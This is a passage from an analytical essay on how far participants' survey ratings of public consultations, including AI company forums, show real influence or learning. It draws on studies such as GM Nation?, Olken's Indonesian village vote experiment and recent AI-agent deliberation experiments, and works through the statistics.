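Even researchers who judge participation by its wider results need self-reports for some purposes. Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, proposed six goals that go beyond any one party's interests, such as educating the public and reducing conflict. One of his measures of education is whether participants felt they knew enough to contribute.

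### Which criteria a participant can judge

In 2000, Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer drew on the academic literature on public participation to list what can go wrong in an exercise. Their acceptance criteria cover whether participants are likely to accept the exercise as fair, and their process criteria cover how well the organisers designed and ran it. The table follows the wording in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, by Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008). The last column applies each criterion to someone taking part in a company's AI forum.

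| Criterion | Type | What it requires | What a participant can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Acceptance | A broadly representative sample of the affected public | Who was in her own group |
| Independence | Acceptance | An unbiased process | Whether anyone pushed her towards a view, but not who edited the briefing |
| Early involvement | Acceptance | A say as soon as value judgements matter | Little, unless she knows the company's timetable |
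| Influence | Acceptance | A genuine impact on policy | Only what she expects |
| Transparency | Acceptance | The public can see what is going on and how decisions are made | Whether the explanation made sense, but not what it left out |
| Resources | Process | What people need to do the task | Whether she had enough time and information |
| Task definition | Process | A clear task | Whether she understood it |
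| Structured decision-making | Process | Good ways to organise the discussion and show how the group decides | Whether she could speak, and whether the summary matched what her group said |
| Cost-effectiveness | Process | Value for money | Almost nothing |

Rowe and colleagues thought surveys were the best way to assess the acceptance criteria, because these depend on how fair people think the exercise was. They thought observers should help to assess the process criteria. Relying on surveys makes sense if you want to know whether people will accept the exercise, but less sense if you want to know whether it had any influence, because participants can only guess. Rowe and colleagues saw this difficulty, noting for example that a very unrepresentative group might think it was representative because its members didn't know that other people held different views.

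Participants can also notice that something is wrong but misidentify the cause. At a series of public meetings in Britain, half the respondents said they hadn't received all the information they wanted. Observers heard people ask questions that the organisers' booklets answered. But the organisers hadn't given anyone time to read the booklets, so printing more information wouldn't have helped.

### What specific questions found in Britain

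Those meetings were part of GM Nation?, a debate that the British government sponsored in 2003 on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. About 1,000 people attended six large meetings, which were open to anyone. Rowe and colleagues received 620 short questionnaires that people filled in at the end and 420 longer ones that they took home and posted back.

On the short questionnaire, 77.7% agreed that "The way the event was run allowed me to have my say." That is about as good as some of the headline figures from AI consultations. But 71.8% of respondents disagreed that the government would take their feedback seriously, and 79.5% thought the event had come too late to influence policy. The overlap between the people who had their say and the people who doubted the government is at least

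77.7 + 71.8 − 100 = 49.5%

so about half the respondents, at a minimum, felt they had a voice but expected to be ignored. People can clearly tell voice from influence if someone asks about them separately.

Rowe and colleagues also analysed which answers on the short questionnaire tended to go together. Answers about influence, timing, transparency and independence formed one group. Answers about representativeness, having a say, having enough time and information, and understanding the task formed another. A single overall score would have hidden that people thought much better of how the organisers ran the meetings than of what the government would do afterwards.

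Some of this pessimism was probably due to who attended. Many people had come to oppose GM crops, and about two-thirds of respondents had a degree. Someone who already distrusts the government will expect it to ignore her, however good the meeting is. Other complaints were easier to act on. For example, 83.3% of those who answered the longer questionnaire said it wasn't clear how the results would be used, and organisers can largely fix that by explaining this at the start.

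### Questionnaires that organisers can adapt

Organisers can take some of their questions from published research. Halvorsen (2001), in *Assessing public participation techniques for comfort, convenience, satisfaction, and deliberation*, developed rating questions for each of the four qualities in the title. She calls a technique deliberative if it lets people express and hear a variety of perspectives. Rating the qualities separately is useful because a low score on each suggests a different remedy. An inconvenient meeting needs a new time or place, while one where people heard only one point of view needs different participants or better moderation. Participants in the two techniques she studied gave fairly high scores on all four qualities. But a survey of participants will understate inconvenience, since the people who found the event most inconvenient didn't come.

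*Public and Patient Engagement Evaluation Tool (PPEET)* (Abelson, 2018), a more detailed instrument from Canadian health care, provides separate questionnaires for participants, project staff and an organisation's leaders. The participant version for one-off events has 21 questions. Two cover the person's background, and the rest cover support for taking part, sharing views, influence and overall impressions, with space for comments on each of these four topics. One item is about whether the organisation will use people's input, and another is about whether the input will make a difference to its work. Both are worth asking because a company could cite a forum's findings in meetings and still build what it had already planned.

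PPEET has weaknesses for this purpose. It has no direct question about pressure or options that the organisers left out. Every statement that participants rate is favourable to the organiser, so people's tendency to agree with statements will make any event look good. Its licence permits educational and public-sector use but not commercial use, so an AI company would probably need permission or its own questions.

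Abelson, Tripp and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version in seven Ontario health organisations (*Supporting the evaluation of public and patient engagement in health system organizations*). Participants returned 152 of 271 questionnaires. Most found the questions easy to understand, but about a fifth of those who gave feedback thought that important questions were missing. One item was about whether taking part had increased people's trust in the organisation. Some said their answer would depend on whether they got a response to their feedback, and others said they had never distrusted the organisation. Many of the staff who ran the survey wanted to remove the item, and the revised questionnaire for one-off events doesn't include it. AI companies that ask participants whether a forum has increased their trust should expect similar problems.

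*The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's 2008 book on environmental decisions, reviews the use of participant surveys. It calls this research valuable but recommends caution for two reasons. A participant's opinion of one thing can colour her opinion of everything else, which is known as a halo effect. People who went through the same process also influence one another, so 100 similar answers may reflect a single shared impression.

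The chapter also describes a case where low ratings were informative. The US Department of Energy had set up public advisory boards at eight sites, most of them contaminated by nuclear weapons production. In a 1997 survey, the two sites with neither long meetings nor standing committees had ratings at or near the bottom. The survey couldn't prove that the lack of these caused the low ratings, but it would have given the department a good idea of where to look for problems.

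### Writing the questions

Specific questions are more useful for finding faults than questions about overall satisfaction, because an organiser can't tell from overall satisfaction what to change. Even questions about nearly the same thing can give very different results. Most people at the GM meetings said they were able to have their say, but on the longer questionnaire 46.7% agreed that "I didn't get the chance to say all that I wanted to say." The second result suggests that allowing more time would help.

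Questionnaires need separate items for process, outcome and influence. For an AI forum, they could ask participants how well the moderator ran their group, whether they agree with the final recommendations, whether anything they said affected those recommendations, and whether they expect the company to act on them. The last two questions should allow "not at all" and "don't know" as answers. When Rowe and colleagues offered "don't know" on whether the sponsors would act on participants' views, about a fifth chose it. Without that option, many of them would probably have picked the middle of the scale and appeared to hold a moderate opinion.

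Organisers also need to ask about pressure and omitted options, which are separate faults. A discussion can be free of pressure because nobody raised the awkward subject. At the GM meetings, only 11.2% thought the facilitator had too much control, but 66.6% disagreed that the event had covered all the relevant issues. The National Academies chapter cites a review of 239 cases by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, who found that more intensive processes sometimes reached consensus by "leaving out participants or ignoring issues".

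For a forum on AI companions, the questions might be:

- Did a moderator, another participant or the software press you to change your view? If so, what happened?
- Was there an option you wanted to discuss that wasn't on the list, including not offering the product at all?
- Did the summary leave out anything important that your group said?

Asking for details might have shown what half the Indian participants in Meta's wearables forum meant when they said the platform sometimes tried to influence opinions. The question about missing options is limited because participants can name only the options they know about.

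Open questions should come before the rating scales, so that the organisers' wording doesn't steer the answers. Rowe and colleagues did this, and the most common complaint, from 98 people, was that the organisers had hardly publicised the meetings. Publicity wasn't one of the nine criteria. Organisers can also show participants a draft of the survey. In *Lessons learned in measuring patient engagement in a Canada-wide childhood disability network*, parent advisers reviewed PPEET before it was used, and the researchers added three items in response.

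Someone other than the sponsor should run the survey and hold the answers. Rowe and colleagues had funding from a charity, the Leverhulme Trust, but still depended on the organisers for access. They used two questionnaires because the organisers didn't want to burden people with a long form at the end of the day. The best time for the survey is at the end of the event or within a few days, with another after the company has announced its decision.

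### What an average hides

Suppose 100 people rate a forum from 0 to 10. Eighty-five give it 9 and fifteen give it 3. The mean is

(85 × 9 + 15 × 3) ÷ 100 = 8.1

which looks excellent. A forum where ninety people gave 8 and ten gave 9 would have the same mean, although nobody there was unhappy. The median, the middle answer when you put them all in order, is even worse at revealing the problem, because it is 9 in the first forum and 8 in the second.

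Publishing the full count would show that fifteen people had a bad time, but not why. To find out why, the organiser has to break the results down by group. If the fifteen were the people who joined by phone and couldn't see the shared screen, scores would differ between phone and computer users but might be about 8.1 for both men and women. Organisers should therefore compare people by how they took part, including their language, device and discussion group, as well as by age, sex and income.

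Small groups create a privacy problem. Some participants in the Ontario study worried that their demographic answers would identify them, and about a third didn't give their income. An outside evaluator can help by keeping individual answers private and telling the company only about the faults they reveal, such as that people on phones couldn't follow the discussion.

### How many people a comparison needs

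Finding a fault takes far fewer people than ranking two processes. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether participants prefer one kind of forum to another, and the true difference is 0.25 standard deviations. This is a realistic size, since the gap on the USE satisfaction items between two of the processes in the DeepMind study was 0.26. The organiser assigns different people to each forum and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's "power"), with only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there isn't one. The standard formula for the number of people in each forum is

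2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 251

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. The study needs about 500 people in total. With 30 in each forum, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.72 standard deviations, so a small pilot that finds no difference has shown very little.

Even 251 people in each forum is too few if participants influence one another. Suppose they talk in groups of ten, and 5% of the variation in ratings comes from which group they were in. The organiser then needs 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45 times as many people, or about 364 in each forum. If there is only one event of each kind, the organiser can't tell whether people preferred the method or just had a better moderator that weekend, however many take part. Having everyone try both processes, as the DeepMind team did, reduces the number of people needed, but this is harder when each process takes a whole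 weekend.

Now suppose that the organiser of the small pilot, with 60 people in all, only wants to find faults. If 5% of participants run into a particular fault and would report it, the chance that at least one of the 60 does so is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the fault affects each participant independently. A bad moderator affects a whole group, so a pilot with many small groups is more likely to reveal the problem than one with a few large ones.

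### Whether sponsors will act on bad results

The main objection is that a sponsor, which usually controls the figures, will publicise the good results and ignore the bad ones. It could also drop a question once it sees the answers, or decide afterwards that 15% of participants being unhappy is acceptable.

Organisers can prevent much of this by having the evaluator publish, before the forum, the questionnaire, the groups to compare and the results that require a response. One rule might be that if more than 10% of participants, or of any listed group, give a rating below 5, the evaluator investigates and the company replies publicly. The forum with a mean of 8.1 would fail this test. Choosing the groups in advance also limits false alarms, because when there are no real differences, about one in twenty comparisons at the 5% level will look significant by chance.

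Some researchers object that fixed criteria may not suit the event, and the complaints about publicity at the GM meetings support this objection. Evaluators can address it by keeping the open questions and reporting anything serious that comes up, even if no threshold was set for it.

A sponsor can still choose easy questions and lenient thresholds. The National Research Council's review, quoted in FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, called the power to define the questions and shape the process "critical", and the same is true of the power to design the survey. Participants or an outside body should have a say in the thresholds, and the evaluator's contract should allow the results to be published without the company's approval. These measures make faults much harder to hide, although the company could still decline to fix them.

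## Do ratings rise when participants have more influence?

Even a survey that the sponsor can't tamper with won't show whether participants had any influence if they would have given the same answers without it. To test this, researchers have to vary how much influence people get and compare their ratings. People tend to give better ratings when they get a vote, but ratings also rise for many reasons unrelated to influence. This is a bigger problem for evaluators than ratings staying flat when people gain influence.

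### Direct votes in Indonesian villages

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from rural Indonesia. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes an experiment in 49 villages applying for money from a national development programme. Each village proposed two projects, such as a road or a water supply. The whole village could have a say in the "general" project, while only women chose the "women's" project.

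Thirty-two of the villages chose their projects at meetings, the programme's normal method. On average 48 people came, out of a village population of about 2,200, and most were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. Olken randomly assigned the other 17 villages to hold a direct vote. The ballot papers had pictures of the projects, and 807 people voted on average, a turnout of 79%. In both kinds of village the options came from small meetings in each hamlet, so the vote was meant to change only how the village made its final choice.

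Voting had almost no effect on the type of general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in voting villages and 61% in meeting villages. Villagers were still much happier where there had been a vote. Olken surveyed about five people in each village. In voting villages, the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme as a whole was 13 points higher. People there were also more willing to help build the project, mostly with their own labour.

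These gains look smaller on the original scale, where 0 is the worst answer and 1 is the best. The 21-point rise in people who thought the project matched their wishes goes with a rise of only 0.059 in the average answer. The question had four possible answers, a third of the scale apart, so if 21% of people moved up by one answer, the average would rise by

0.21 × ⅓ = 0.07

The vote therefore raised satisfaction about as much as if one villager in five had moved up one step on the scale. That is a worthwhile improvement, though the abstract's phrase "dramatically higher satisfaction" is a bit strong.

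There are good reasons to think the vote itself pleased people. Men's ratings of the general project rose, but their ratings of the women's project, on which they had no vote, showed no clear change. Women could vote on both, and their ratings of both rose, although the evidence is weaker for the women's project. Villagers' approval of their village head and of Indonesia's president stayed about the same, so the vote hadn't simply made people happier with government in general. Voting did change where some of the projects were built, which could also have affected satisfaction. But when Olken controlled for the type of project, its location and each person's own preferences, the gain in satisfaction with the programme fell only from 0.103 to 0.087.

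So ratings can respond to a change in who decides, but it is less clear that they were responding to influence. One vote among 807 almost never changes a result, so each villager gained a share in the decision but very little power over it. Most people in the meeting villages also took no part in the final choice, so the vote increased participation as well as people's say. Members of an AI forum are already taking part, and a binding vote might please them less than it pleased villagers who would otherwise have stayed at home.

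The ratings also don't show who gained power. Voting moved women's projects into poorer hamlets, which suggests that poorer women gained power. But some evidence suggests that voting also moved the type of project closer to what village leaders wanted. Olken thinks that leaders may have had more control over which projects the poorer hamlets nominated. Women in voting villages liked the result better than women in meeting villages did, but their ratings don't show whether they had taken control from the village elite or voted for its ideas.

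The villagers' vote gave them limited power, because it decided only what to apply for. Delegates from all the villages in the area then chose which applications to fund, approving 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects. Villagers answered the survey before the delegates decided, so their high ratings were for choosing a proposal that would probably get no money. This makes the experiment more like an AI consultation than it first appears.

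### Getting a vote and getting your way

In Indonesia, the effect of the vote could be separated from the effect of its result because the result changed so little. The two are usually hard to separate, since the people who praise a procedure are often the people who won. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) separated them in 28 experiments in Sweden.

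In nine of these experiments, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 each on average, and had them choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and keeping it for a party. Each class talked it over for about 20 minutes and then decided by a method the researchers had picked at random, such as a direct vote. The other experiments used imaginary cases. A participant might read that her municipality had banned religious symbols in schools, and that politicians, officials or citizens had made the decision. Everyone had said beforehand which outcome they wanted, so the researchers knew who had got it.

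Who made the decision had a statistically significant effect on fairness ratings in 13 of the 15 experiments that compared a direct vote with a decision by politicians or experts. Discussion before a vote had less effect. In one experiment, it made no significant difference whether the debate had been calm or spiteful. In another, letting a class discuss the money before voting did not make the vote seem fairer. People who can vote may think a procedure is fair even without a chance to speak.

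Getting the outcome they wanted raised people's fairness ratings in 25 of the 27 main experiments, often by as much as the decision method did or more. Esaiasson and colleagues found that winning had about twice as much effect as the method on whether people accepted the decision. The remaining experiment asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, then a live political issue. They thought a referendum was fairer than a council decision, but they weren't significantly more willing to accept the result.

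This makes it hard to compare two consultations by their ratings. Imagine that a binding vote adds 1 point to a person's fairness rating and that getting her way adds 2. If a forum with a binding vote splits down the middle, its average rises by

1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2

If a purely advisory forum makes recommendations that all its members like, its average rises by

1 × 2 = 2

The two forums get the same rating, although only the one with the vote had any power. Advisory forums can easily get ratings as high as forums with power, because people agree more easily on attractive principles when none of them has to give anything up.

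### When being heard backfires

Some researchers have found that giving people a say and then ignoring it can backfire. The psychologist Robert Folger, who ran an early experiment on voice in 1977, and his colleagues later described a "frustration effect", in which people who have a say and still get a result they think is unfair can resent it more than people who never had a say. Stacy Ulbig argued in *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008) that having a say does little for people's trust in government unless they think it has some influence. In research on workplaces, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) used the term "pseudo-voice" for managers asking for employees' opinions without intending to use them. Employees who suspected this spoke up less and had more conflicts with one another.

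These findings are hard to reconcile with Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, in which students thought a procedure was fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to change anything. The results may differ because of what people knew and how much they cared about the outcome. The students had little reason to think that the experimenter was pretending to listen, and the session was soon over, whereas an employee can watch what happens to her suggestions month after month. If this is right, voice without influence pleases people until they lose something they care about or realise that nobody was listening. Organisers who survey participants at the end of a forum are therefore likely to get higher ratings than they would later, because participants have spoken but don't yet know what the company will do.

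### An experiment in which nobody had any influence

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 experiment mostly by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how much ratings can change while participants' influence stays the same. In the experiment, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals about work: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and giving domestic applicants priority over foreign ones. The researchers then told participants that each decision had gone against their vote. They had made up the decisions because they were studying losers' consent and needed everyone to lose. Since no participant had any influence over the results, any differences in ratings must have come from something else.

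The experiment tested two features, and participants got one, both or neither. One was a spoken conversation of about 45 minutes in which an AI interviewer asked people about their lives, their jobs and their views on the three subjects. The other was a chart of other people's views, which participants explored after voting. Each person appeared as a small figure, positioned by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. The website steered participants towards three of these people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. Participants could read about each person's life and hear recordings from their interview. On average, they listened for about six minutes.

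The table shows how many standard deviations higher each group's ratings were than those of people who got neither feature. The last column adds up the team's separate estimates.

| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trusted the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understood the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Would abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
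| Learned about the topics | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The interview made people feel heard, and the display made them trust the process. Both effects are large, and the display's effect on trust is bigger than any difference between processes in the Google DeepMind study. Both came from changing how it felt to take part. An evaluator who took high trust as a sign of influence would have concluded that the people who saw the display had more influence.

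The column for both features has a surprise in it. If the effects on trust simply added up, people who got both would score 0.19 + 0.71 = 0.90. They scored 0.53 less than that:

0.19 + 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.37

The −0.53 is an interaction, meaning that the display raised trust much less among people who had already given an interview, by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted worse when the decision went against them, which roughly fits the frustration effect. If so, listening to people at length makes them harder to please when they lose, which would be awkward for organisers.

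The evidence for the interaction is fairly thin, though. Only 42 people got both features, so the true interaction could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.95. The comparison between people with and without an interview is also less reliable than the one for the display. The team invited back people who had done the interview earlier and recruited new people for the groups without one, so anyone who hated the interview could have stayed away.

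### What the participants' answers got wrong

Among the statements about trust, the display had its biggest effect on "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process." Agreement was about 1.5 points higher among people who saw the display. But the vote results were invented. Although the people shown and their recordings were real, they weren't a fair sample, because the team had picked them so that their average support would fit those results. Someone who backed the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, while an opponent saw one that averaged 63.

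In follow-up interviews with 22 participants, some who hadn't seen the display called the process a "black box" and suspected that somebody had rigged it. They were right about the results. Some who had seen the display also wondered whether the percentages were real, but hearing their own recordings convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The display therefore seems to have raised trust partly by calming a correct suspicion. A company could do the same without inventing anything, by showing participants one another's authentic and moving testimony and then making the decision it had already planned.

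The 0.51 for feeling heard is an average of three questions, whose results differed. The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by almost 2 points. It had no clear effect on whether people thought their input was valuable, and none on whether they thought the proposals reflected their own opinions and experiences. That last question is the closest of the three to influence. Answers to it correlated poorly with answers to the other two, and Fulay and colleagues suspect that they worded it badly. They may have, since it asks people to agree or disagree that their opinions were "not reflected in any way". But participants may also have been drawing a sensible distinction between an interviewer who listens and a proposal that takes account of what they said. If so, a specific question can reveal a lack of influence that doesn't show in the average.

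The answers about learning are doubtful for another reason. People who saw the display said they had learned much more about the topics, but the researchers didn't test what anyone knew. People who had the interview also said they had learned more about the topics, although its questions were only about themselves. They even reported learning more about other people's experiences and opinions, although those who hadn't seen the display had been shown nobody else's experiences. Putting your own opinions into words can feel like learning, and in a way it is, but the researchers asked how much people had learned about the topics and about others.

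Reported and measured changes of opinion also differed. People who saw the display were somewhat more likely to say that their views had changed, by 0.32 SD, just short of statistical significance. But when the team compared their support for the proposals before and after, it found no clear effect. People seem to have misreported whether their views changed, although the measurement could have missed real changes because it used average support for each proposal. The display showed each person a crowd that tended to disagree with her, so supporters may have become less keen while opponents became keener, leaving the average unchanged.

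The comparison also makes the new features look better than they otherwise would, because people who got neither feature voted, learned that they had lost and got almost no explanation. One said they really hadn't felt heard and thought it was "some bull". Few real consultations offer participants so little, so adding a display to a forum that already has good discussions would probably raise trust by less than 0.71 SD.

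### Speaking for yourself or through an agent

The Google DeepMind study, published in November 2026, is larger and compared three processes that could be used in practice. Anthis and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, sex, race and political affiliation, and kept 746 people after removing 68 who failed an attention check. Each person tried all three processes, each on a different subject, such as deepfakes or AI in education.

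On the 10-point slider at the end, participants gave an average of 7.6 to discussing the budget themselves, 6.9 to having an AI agent discuss it for them, and 6.1 to leaving it to a single AI model after an interview. People clearly preferred more active roles. The abstract adds that agents "recovered" 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This means that if you start at the rating for the single AI and head towards the rating for direct discussion, agents get you 68% of the way there. The figure comes from the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process:

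0.26 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 68%

The team measured satisfaction in two other ways, and the same calculation gives lower figures for both.

| Rating | Agents above single AI (SD) | Direct discussion above single AI (SD) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Liking during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
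| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(The rounded fairness figures here give 83%.) The 68% is accurate, but it is the most favourable of three satisfaction results for the same people and processes. Someone who read only the 40% would think that agents were a poor substitute for taking part. Neither figure is more correct than the other, so readers need to see all three results.

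Percentages like these are also shaky, because they divide one small difference by another. On fairness, direct discussion beat agents by somewhere between −0.01 and 0.12 SD. If the 0.30 in the table is exactly right, agents recovered anything from

(0.30 − 0.12) ÷ 0.30 = 60%

to slightly more than the whole gap. There is a further catch in what the agents were competing with. "Direct discussion" meant talking to four AI agents that played members of the public. When the team asked participants to compare having an agent with a discussion among human beings, they were split about evenly.

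### The missing answer about influence

After each process, Anthis and colleagues asked participants how much influence they'd had over the outcome. The answers could have shown whether people noticed differences in influence, but the team reported them only as part of a fairness score, averaged with the answers to four other questions. Direct discussion and agents had nearly equal fairness scores, which could hide a much larger gap in perceived influence, particularly if people thought direct discussion gave them more influence but was also more biased. The team has promised to release its data, so other researchers should be able to compare the influence ratings separately.

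It is also unclear whether the three processes gave people different amounts of actual influence. Each participant was one of five people in the direct discussion, and with the single AI, each participant's interview was one of five that the model used. Participants stated their preferred budgets before each process, so the team could have checked how close the final budget came to each person's preference, but it published this comparison only for simulated personas.

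The team did publish how much participants changed their own minds. Their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average in direct discussion and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. This suggests an explanation for the higher satisfaction other than influence. A participant who comes to agree with the group will like its budget better, even if she had no influence on it. The published averages don't show whether people moved towards the final budget, so this is only a possibility. But an organiser who saw only her satisfaction couldn't tell whether she had influenced the group or the group had influenced her.

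### Assertive agents

One result does seem to connect ratings to influence. The team randomly made some agents less cooperative, so that they pushed harder for what their participant wanted. People with these agents more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves. If the agents' manner had no effect, a difference this large would turn up only about 2% of the time. In separate experiments with simulated personas, less cooperative agents also won budgets closer to what their personas had asked for. People may have preferred the agents that got them more, but the preferences and the budget gains were measured in different experiments.

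They may have, but the study doesn't show it. It never measured what the human participants' agents achieved, and the advantage for personas was small. In a version of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, each step down a 10-point scale of cooperativeness brought the final budget 0.34 percentage points closer to the persona's own. Going from the most cooperative agent to the least was therefore worth about

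9 × 0.34 ≈ 3.1 points

People may simply like to see someone argue for them. Most would notice an agent that argued for them, but few would notice a budget that was three points closer to their wishes. One participant complained that "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", which is about the argument rather than the budget.

A second result makes the link to influence look weaker. People with less cooperative agents also favoured the single AI more relative to direct discussion, though neither process involved an agent acting for them. If less cooperative agents had only made the agent process more attractive, this comparison shouldn't have changed. Perhaps people who had watched an agent argue well for them thought less of their own efforts.

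Even if people rate an agent higher for winning, this would be a poor reason to call the process better. The budget is fixed, so one participant's gain leaves less for priorities that others may have wanted. An organiser who gave everyone a more aggressive agent might raise satisfaction without improving anyone's share. Participants seemed aware of the danger, as 80% were at least moderately worried about people manipulating a system like this.

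### Influence that participants can't see

The persona experiments are more useful for measuring what ratings are likely to miss. In the Gemini version, a persona's budget matched its own group's final budget by 74.99 points out of 100 on average. It matched the budgets of groups that it hadn't joined by 68.77. Taking part was therefore worth

74.99 − 68.77 = 6.22 points

and the remaining 68.77 points of agreement needed no influence at all. A participant who sees that a budget is 75% in line with her wishes could easily credit herself with much more than 6 points of it.

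Small details of the procedure changed this 6-point benefit of taking part quite a lot. Agents that spoke last in each round did 1.75 points better than agents that spoke first, and agents that stated their persona's preferences as numbers did 2.45 points better than those that didn't. The model an agent ran on also mattered in the main version of the experiment, which used models from several companies, and Claude had the most influence.

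A human participant would have trouble reporting any of this. She could notice that her agent spoke first, but not that this put her at a disadvantage, and she can't compare her agent with one built on another model. Asking participants whether the process was fair is therefore a poor way to find such problems, even if they are serious. Anthis and colleagues found them by running thousands of discussions and comparing the budgets. The organiser of a single forum can't do that, but can at least rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model.

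### How much a high rating should change your mind

Participants' ratings depend on things they can see and feel, such as whether they could vote, whether someone listened to them, whether they heard from other people and whether they won. But their influence in an AI consultation depends mostly on whether the company uses their advice, and they usually give their ratings before they can know that.

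A rough calculation shows how little a high rating should count for here. An evaluator starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that a forum had real influence. She expects a forum with influence to get high ratings 90% of the time, and a forum without it to get them 80% of the time. The 80% is a guess, but all the published ratings from advisory AI consultations have been favourable, so it isn't an outlandish one. If the ratings are high, the chance that the forum had influence becomes

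0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

which is hardly different from where she started. If the ratings are low, it becomes

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 33%

so bad ratings would tell her considerably more. To learn much from good ones, she would need a question that people without influence rarely answer favourably. A direct question about influence might come closer, especially if participants answered it after finding out what the company did.

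None of these experiments isolates the effect of real power on ratings. Olken gave villagers a vote and a reason to take part at the same time, the MIT team gave nobody any power, and the DeepMind team changed who did the talking. A company could test this effect by running many small groups with the same agenda, briefing and moderators. It would promise half of the groups, chosen at random, that it would adopt their recommendation on some limited question, and tell the others truthfully that it would only consider theirs. Participants would then rate satisfaction, fairness and influence separately. If both halves gave the same ratings, such ratings could not be used as evidence of influence. The experiment would need several hundred people, which is well within the size of the forums that companies already run, but the company would have to keep its promise to adopt the recommendations.

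## Do ratings agree with tests, records and outside observers?

Outsiders cannot easily check whether participants influenced a company, because the company's reasons for a decision are mostly private. Learning and discussion are easier to check. Researchers can test a participant who says she learned a lot, and if she says everyone had a chance to speak, they can count who spoke. Such comparisons suggest that participants judge some things well and others poorly. They can be surprisingly poor at judging how much they have learned, and learning is a large part of what people praised about Meta's chatbot forum.

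### Feeling that you have learned

The best evidence comes from physics classes at Harvard University. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 students. In one, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups, which swapped methods for the second topic, so every student had one class of each kind. At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. The researcher who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials.

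Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than those in the lectures but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower, so someone choosing between the two formats on ratings alone would have picked the lectures.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook a smooth explanation for learning. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who thought the instructor was effective, by which they mostly meant clear and well organised, rated their learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the researchers accounted for this, the type of class no longer predicted the ratings. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a short video of a lecturer who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. These viewers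 thought they would remember less than people who saw a fluent version, but they remembered just as much.

Beginners also have trouble judging their own progress, because they need some knowledge of a subject to see what they still don't know. Students who started with a better grasp of physics gave ratings that matched their test scores more closely. Most people in an AI forum are closer to beginners than to those students.

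Other studies of teaching give mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes*, found that a hands-on workshop was associated with higher knowledge and confidence but not with higher satisfaction, although only 39 students answered their questionnaire. But medical students in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt they had learned more in the interactive sessions. They already had degrees and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges. So ratings of learning aren't always misleading, but an organiser who has only the ratings can't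 tell whether they are.

A deliberative forum resembles both kinds of class. Participants struggle with a problem together in small groups, but the expert panels and briefing videos are more like lectures. A company that replaced an hour of argument with a well-made video could plausibly raise participants' ratings of their learning while teaching them less.

What organisers say beforehand can also change the ratings. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that active classes feel less effective than they are. By the end of the semester, 75% of students said this had helped them feel more favourable towards the method. There was no comparison group, and what the instructor said was true. But an organiser who opens a forum by saying that confusion and disagreement are signs of good deliberation may get higher ratings for the same discussion.

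### Brazil and the knowledge test

Meta's 2023 chatbot forum is one of the few AI consultations that both collected participants' ratings and tested their knowledge. Participants answered five questions about chatbots before and after the event. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the five questions, calculated from the figures Chang and colleagues published for each one.

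| Country | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 29.9% | 33.6% | +3.7 |
| Germany | 36.4% | 47.8% | +11.4 |
| Spain | 35.1% | 44.6% | +9.5 |
| United States | 40.7% | 50.1% | +9.5 |

(The changes come from the unrounded averages.) For Brazil, the calculation is

(5.4 + 3.2 − 1.7 + 7.4 + 4.4) ÷ 5 ≈ 3.7

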